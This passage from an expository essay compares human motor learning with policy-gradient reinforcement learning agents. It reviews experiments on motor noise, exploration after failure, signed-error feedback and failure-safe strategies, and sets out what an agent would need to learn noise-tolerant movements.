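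In the noisiest condition, people earned a reward for a correct reach on 34 per cent of trials and for an incorrect one on another 12 per cent. Ten other people did the task without added noise, while the computer withheld enough rewards to keep the reward rate at 34 per cent. They learned about as well as they did with full rewards. False rewards therefore seem to do more harm than missing ones, although a small effect of missing rewards could easily go undetected in a group of ten.

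Motor noise hinders the search for tolerant solutions by hiding which of the learner's own choices earned the reward, but it also helps by making a tolerant solution more advantageous. In the rectangle example, a learner of this kind would drift towards the square at a rate proportional to $\sigma_e^2(\sigma_e^2+\sigma_m^2)$, so more motor noise would speed up the drift as long as the noise stayed small. These experiments couldn't measure that benefit, because reaches in all directions were equally tolerant.

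Execution noise is not entirely fixed in people either. In *Reward Pays the Cost of Noise Reduction in Motor and Cognitive Control*, Manohar, Chong and colleagues (2015) propose that people can make the effort to be more precise when the reward is high enough. In their eye-movement task, reward changed speed and accuracy less in 19 people with Parkinson's disease than in 22 healthy people, as the model predicts if precision takes people with Parkinson's more effort. On this account, people could reduce some of the noise that remains after practice, but the reward isn't worth the effort.

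The comparison therefore fails on noise for most agents. An agent has exact access to its exploration noise, and the designer can switch that noise off, which is why the annealed rectangle learner stopped well short of the square. The comparison would hold better for a robot whose motors add errors that neither it nor its designer can remove. Such a robot would also receive false rewards, as the patients did.

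### Exploring after a failure

People vary their movements more after a failure. In the virtual pool game used in *Isolating error-based and reward-based learning in a real-world task via gradual perturbations*, players made larger and more variable changes to their shots after a miss, whichever kind of feedback they received.

*Age-dependent predictors of effective reinforcement motor learning across childhood* uses a penguin game to show how this habit develops. Hill and colleagues tested 298 children and 87 adults across four versions of the game. Their model, in which players explore only after a failure, fitted the data better than 30 other variants. In the hardest version, exploration rose almost fourfold between the ages of 3 and 17, while motor noise fell by about 40 per cent. These changes are consistent with simulations of the game, in which exploring more works better when motor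 noise is low.

Children aged three to eight learned much better when the game had seven separate targets, one that always worked and six that never did. In this version, a model with exploration described 86 per cent of three- to five-year-olds better than pure noise did, compared with 43 per cent in the hardest version. How much a child explores therefore depends on the task as well as on age. The study compared different children at each age, so differences in memory or attention may also have contributed.

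Exploring after failures could favour tolerant solutions in a way that basic policy gradient does not. Suppose a learner knows only two rectangles, the square and the strip, and occasionally tries the one it isn't using. It switches if that attempt is a hit. With the hit-or-miss score and errors of 0.1, the square hits 84 per cent of the time and the strip 38 per cent. If the learner tries the alternative at random moments, it spends about 2.2 times as long with the square as with the strip. If it tries the alternative only after a miss, the ratio becomes

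$$\frac{0.84\times0.62}{0.38\times0.16}\approx 8.6 .$$

Throws from the strip miss more often, so a learner that changes its throw after a miss is more likely to leave the strip, even though it never estimates a gradient. If practised throwers owe some of their tolerance to abandoning throws that have just failed, their success is weaker evidence about agents whose exploration doesn't depend on the last result. None of these experiments offered people a choice between equally good movements that differed in tolerance, so nobody has measured how large the effect is.

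### Is human exploration random?

Standard policy-gradient methods draw each deviation independently of the last. Van der Kooij, Smeets and colleagues (2025), in *The sign of exploration during reward-based motor learning*, tested whether people do the same. They asked 61 people to rub out a circle on a tablet with a pen. The circle turned green if they used the correct force, a hidden value on a scale from 0 to 100, and red if they didn't.

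After failures, people repeated the direction of their last change in force in 40 to 41 per cent of cases. If the forces were independent draws, this would happen a third of the time, because three draws rise twice or fall twice in a row only when the middle value of the three comes second.

For 31 of the participants, the reward zone stayed fixed at 5 units on either side of the correct force. They started about 51 units away on average, and their forces had a standard deviation of about 7.9. If they had varied their force independently on each attempt around an unchanging aim, they would have hit a zone that far away less than once in a hundred million attempts. The typical participant still found five correct forces in 300 attempts, though six people found none. The researchers simulated four models of random exploration, and none repeated directions as often as these people did. One model,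 which explores more widely after a long run of failures, could match how much they learned.

For the other 30 people, the reward zone followed their recent performance, and the models could produce as many repetitions if exploration was small. The fixed zone therefore provides clearer evidence, but even there, people who repeated directions more often did not learn significantly more. Human movements also drift slowly for reasons unrelated to exploration, which may account for some of the repetitions.

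The comparison is also difficult because an observer can't infer how much someone explores directly from how much their behaviour varies. Zai, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the motor exploration in reinforcement learning*, studied 18 zebra finches that heard a burst of noise whenever they sang one syllable at the wrong pitch. All the birds moved away from the penalised pitch over days, but half of them received more penalties in the evening than in the morning because a daily rhythm pulled their pitch the wrong way. A learner whose whole behaviour followed the gradient would not show this daily rise in penalties.

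Zai and colleagues explain it with a model in which the bird explores through only part of its variation in pitch and learns only from that part. They estimate that this exploration made up 61 per cent of the variance in pitch on average, and between 41 and 91 per cent in individual birds. Evidence from damage to the brain area thought to generate the exploration supports the division, because the extent of the damage correlated more closely with the fall in estimated exploration (0.80) than with the fall in total variance (0.54).

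They also asked 14 people to repeat the syllable "da" while noise penalised some pitches. Unlike the birds, people explored more during the penalties, and they sometimes changed pitch abruptly. Half of the 103 abrupt changes followed a recent penalty, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. But Zai and colleagues' method counts only independent variation as exploration. If people search in one direction for several attempts, as van der Kooij and colleagues' results suggest, the method would wrongly count part of that search as background drift.

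People and policy-gradient agents both need to vary their actions to learn from a score. In a curling task from *Reinforcement drives within- not between-trial motor adaptation*, people could correct themselves only between attempts, and those who varied more at the start learned faster. People and agents are less alike in how they vary. People react to failures and may keep searching in one direction, which lets them find distant solutions that a learner with small, independent deviations would miss.

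### Signed errors and predictions

People usually see where their movement ended as well as whether it succeeded. Garibbo, Ludwig and colleagues (2022), in *What deep reinforcement learning tells us about human motor learning and vice-versa*, used a mirror to separate the two kinds of information. Suppose a hand lands five centimetres to the left of a target, but the screen shows it five centimetres to the right. A score based on distance is the same with or without the mirror, but the mirror reverses the signed error, so a person who corrects it moves further from the target.

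Earlier experiments had found that people get worse when the mirror reversal begins. Garibbo and colleagues simulated three kinds of reinforcement learning, and all three kept improving:

- REINFORCE, the policy-gradient rule behind Haith's model, uses only actions and scores.
- DDPG learns to predict the score from the action and follows the slope of its prediction.
- A model-based method learns to predict where the hand will land and adjusts the action to improve the predicted result.

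They then built a fourth method, MB-DPG, that starts from the observed landing point. If $a$ is the action, $y$ the observed position, $\hat y$ the predicted position and $r$ the reward, it changes the action in the direction of

$$\frac{dr}{dy}\cdot\frac{d\hat y}{da}.$$

The first factor is the signed error, which the mirror flips. The second is the learner's prediction of how a change in the action will move the hand, and it keeps its old sign until the learner has relearned it. Until then, the product of the two has the wrong sign, and performance worsens, as it does in people.

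Garibbo and colleagues matched the human curves more closely by slowing the learning of the prediction, limiting the response to large errors and adding a non-visual sense of where the arm is. The close match is therefore partly due to tuning, but the initial worsening appeared without these changes. That worsening is good evidence that people use signed errors when they have them, though it doesn't rule out that people also learn from scores.

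Richer feedback also speeds up learning. When a simulated arm had to learn to reach one target from scratch, MB-DPG and the model-based method did better than REINFORCE and DDPG. The gap was much larger with 50 targets. MB-DPG also performed better when its predictions were wrong, but the test favored it. The test shifted all the predicted positions by a constant amount, which barely changes the slope $d\hat y/da$, the only part of the prediction that MB-DPG uses.

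People who reach the solution manifold sooner have more practice left to compare the solutions on it, though learning faster is not the same as finding tolerant solutions.

A person who sees an error during a movement can also correct it before the movement ends, which can make the learned solution look robust. In another part of the study by Therrien and colleagues, the cerebellar patients could see a cursor. They set off closer to the visible target and steered the cursor along the way, so they seemed to have learned almost the whole 15-degree shift. When the cursor disappeared, they went back almost to their original reach, whereas they kept what they had learned from hits and misses after that feedback stopped.

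Simulated walking robots, like people, can correct themselves as they move, because they read their sensors at every step. The comparison therefore holds better for the feedback people and robots use while acting than for the feedback they learn from. Hiding the error in an experiment may not make people learn from reward alone. *Motor learning mechanisms are not modified by feedback manipulations* reports signs of both error-based and reward-based learning in a real-world task, whichever feedback people received.

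### What failure costs and where learning starts

People learning a risky movement have to stay safe while they practise, whereas a simulated robot can fall a million times without harm. This need for safety may affect which solutions people try. Babič, Kunavar and colleagues (2025), in *Success-efficient/failure-safe strategy for hierarchical reinforcement motor learning*, had 20 young men stand up from a squat while a machine pulled them backwards. The faster they rose, the harder it pulled. An attempt failed if they had to take a step to keep their balance. Each man practised until he had succeeded 60 times, failing about 24 times on average along the way.

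Babič and colleagues propose that people switch between two goals, choosing a safer movement after a failure and looking for one that takes less effort after successes. The men did lean further into the pull after a failure, as measured by the area between the path of the body's centre of mass and a straight line. This area was 26 square centimetres larger in the first success after a failure than in the last success before it. Between consecutive successes it shrank by only 1.5 square centimetres, which could be chance. The men also tensed opposing thigh muscles less over a run of successes, which is better evidence that they were saving effort.

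The change after failures also has a simpler explanation. The men fell backwards at first, so leaning forward was the obvious correction, whether or not they had switched to a safety goal. A simulation with separate rewards for safety and effort behaved much like the men, but this doesn't rule out the simpler explanation.

Babič and colleagues also argue that people explore more after a harmless failure, but first return to a safe movement after a failure that could injure them. If so, experiments with pennies and cartoon penguins may be a poor guide to how people learn dangerous skills.

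The size of the penalty for failing also affects which aim is best on average. In the earlier example, the score rises towards an edge and then drops by about 100 points. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the best aim is about 0.35 short of the edge. With the same noise and a drop of only 1 point, the best aim is about 0.17 short. A designer can build such a penalty into an agent's reward, as in cliff walking, but it creates a margin only while the agent's actions vary.

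A learner's existing skills may matter as much as any of this. Adults have spent years learning to reach, throw and stand, and Garibbo and colleagues note that no human learning curve exists for basic reaching, because people acquire it throughout childhood. A person's first attempt at a new throw therefore draws on movements that have already worked in many situations. A robot controller that starts from random parameters has no such movements to draw on. When noise fades early or practice is short, the starting point largely determines which solution the learner finds. Language models are closer to people because they learn from vast amounts of text before reward training, although that text may contain shortcuts as well as sound methods.

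### What an agent would need

People show that a learner with permanent noise, rich feedback and prior knowledge can find robust solutions. An agent wouldn't need all three for the comparison to hold.

For gradient-based training to favor solutions that tolerate noise, the agent's actions must vary throughout training roughly as they will in use, and its objective must average over that variation. The agent must also be unable to remove the noise, or it may become steadier instead of moving to a more tolerant solution. Noise in the motors or the simulator meets this condition better than the policy's own randomness. The agent must also keep exploring, because it can't learn from noise it doesn't encounter.

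Training can favor tolerant solutions without signed errors, since a score is enough to rank solutions and a simulated agent can make up for poorer feedback with far more attempts than a person could. Prior knowledge isn't necessary either, but without it the agent may start so far from any tolerant solution that it never reaches one. In that case the designer has to supply a better starting point, wider exploration or much longer training.

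Even an agent with all the advantages people have should be robust only to disturbances like those it practised with. Before the squat-to-stand experiment, the men could stand up from a squat without difficulty. After they had succeeded 60 times with the pull on, Babič and colleagues switched it off without warning, and none of the 20 stood up without taking a step. When the men were later told that the pull was off, they began the movement almost as they had before the experiment, but most still failed on the first attempt. Their movement took about a dozen more attempts to return to normal.
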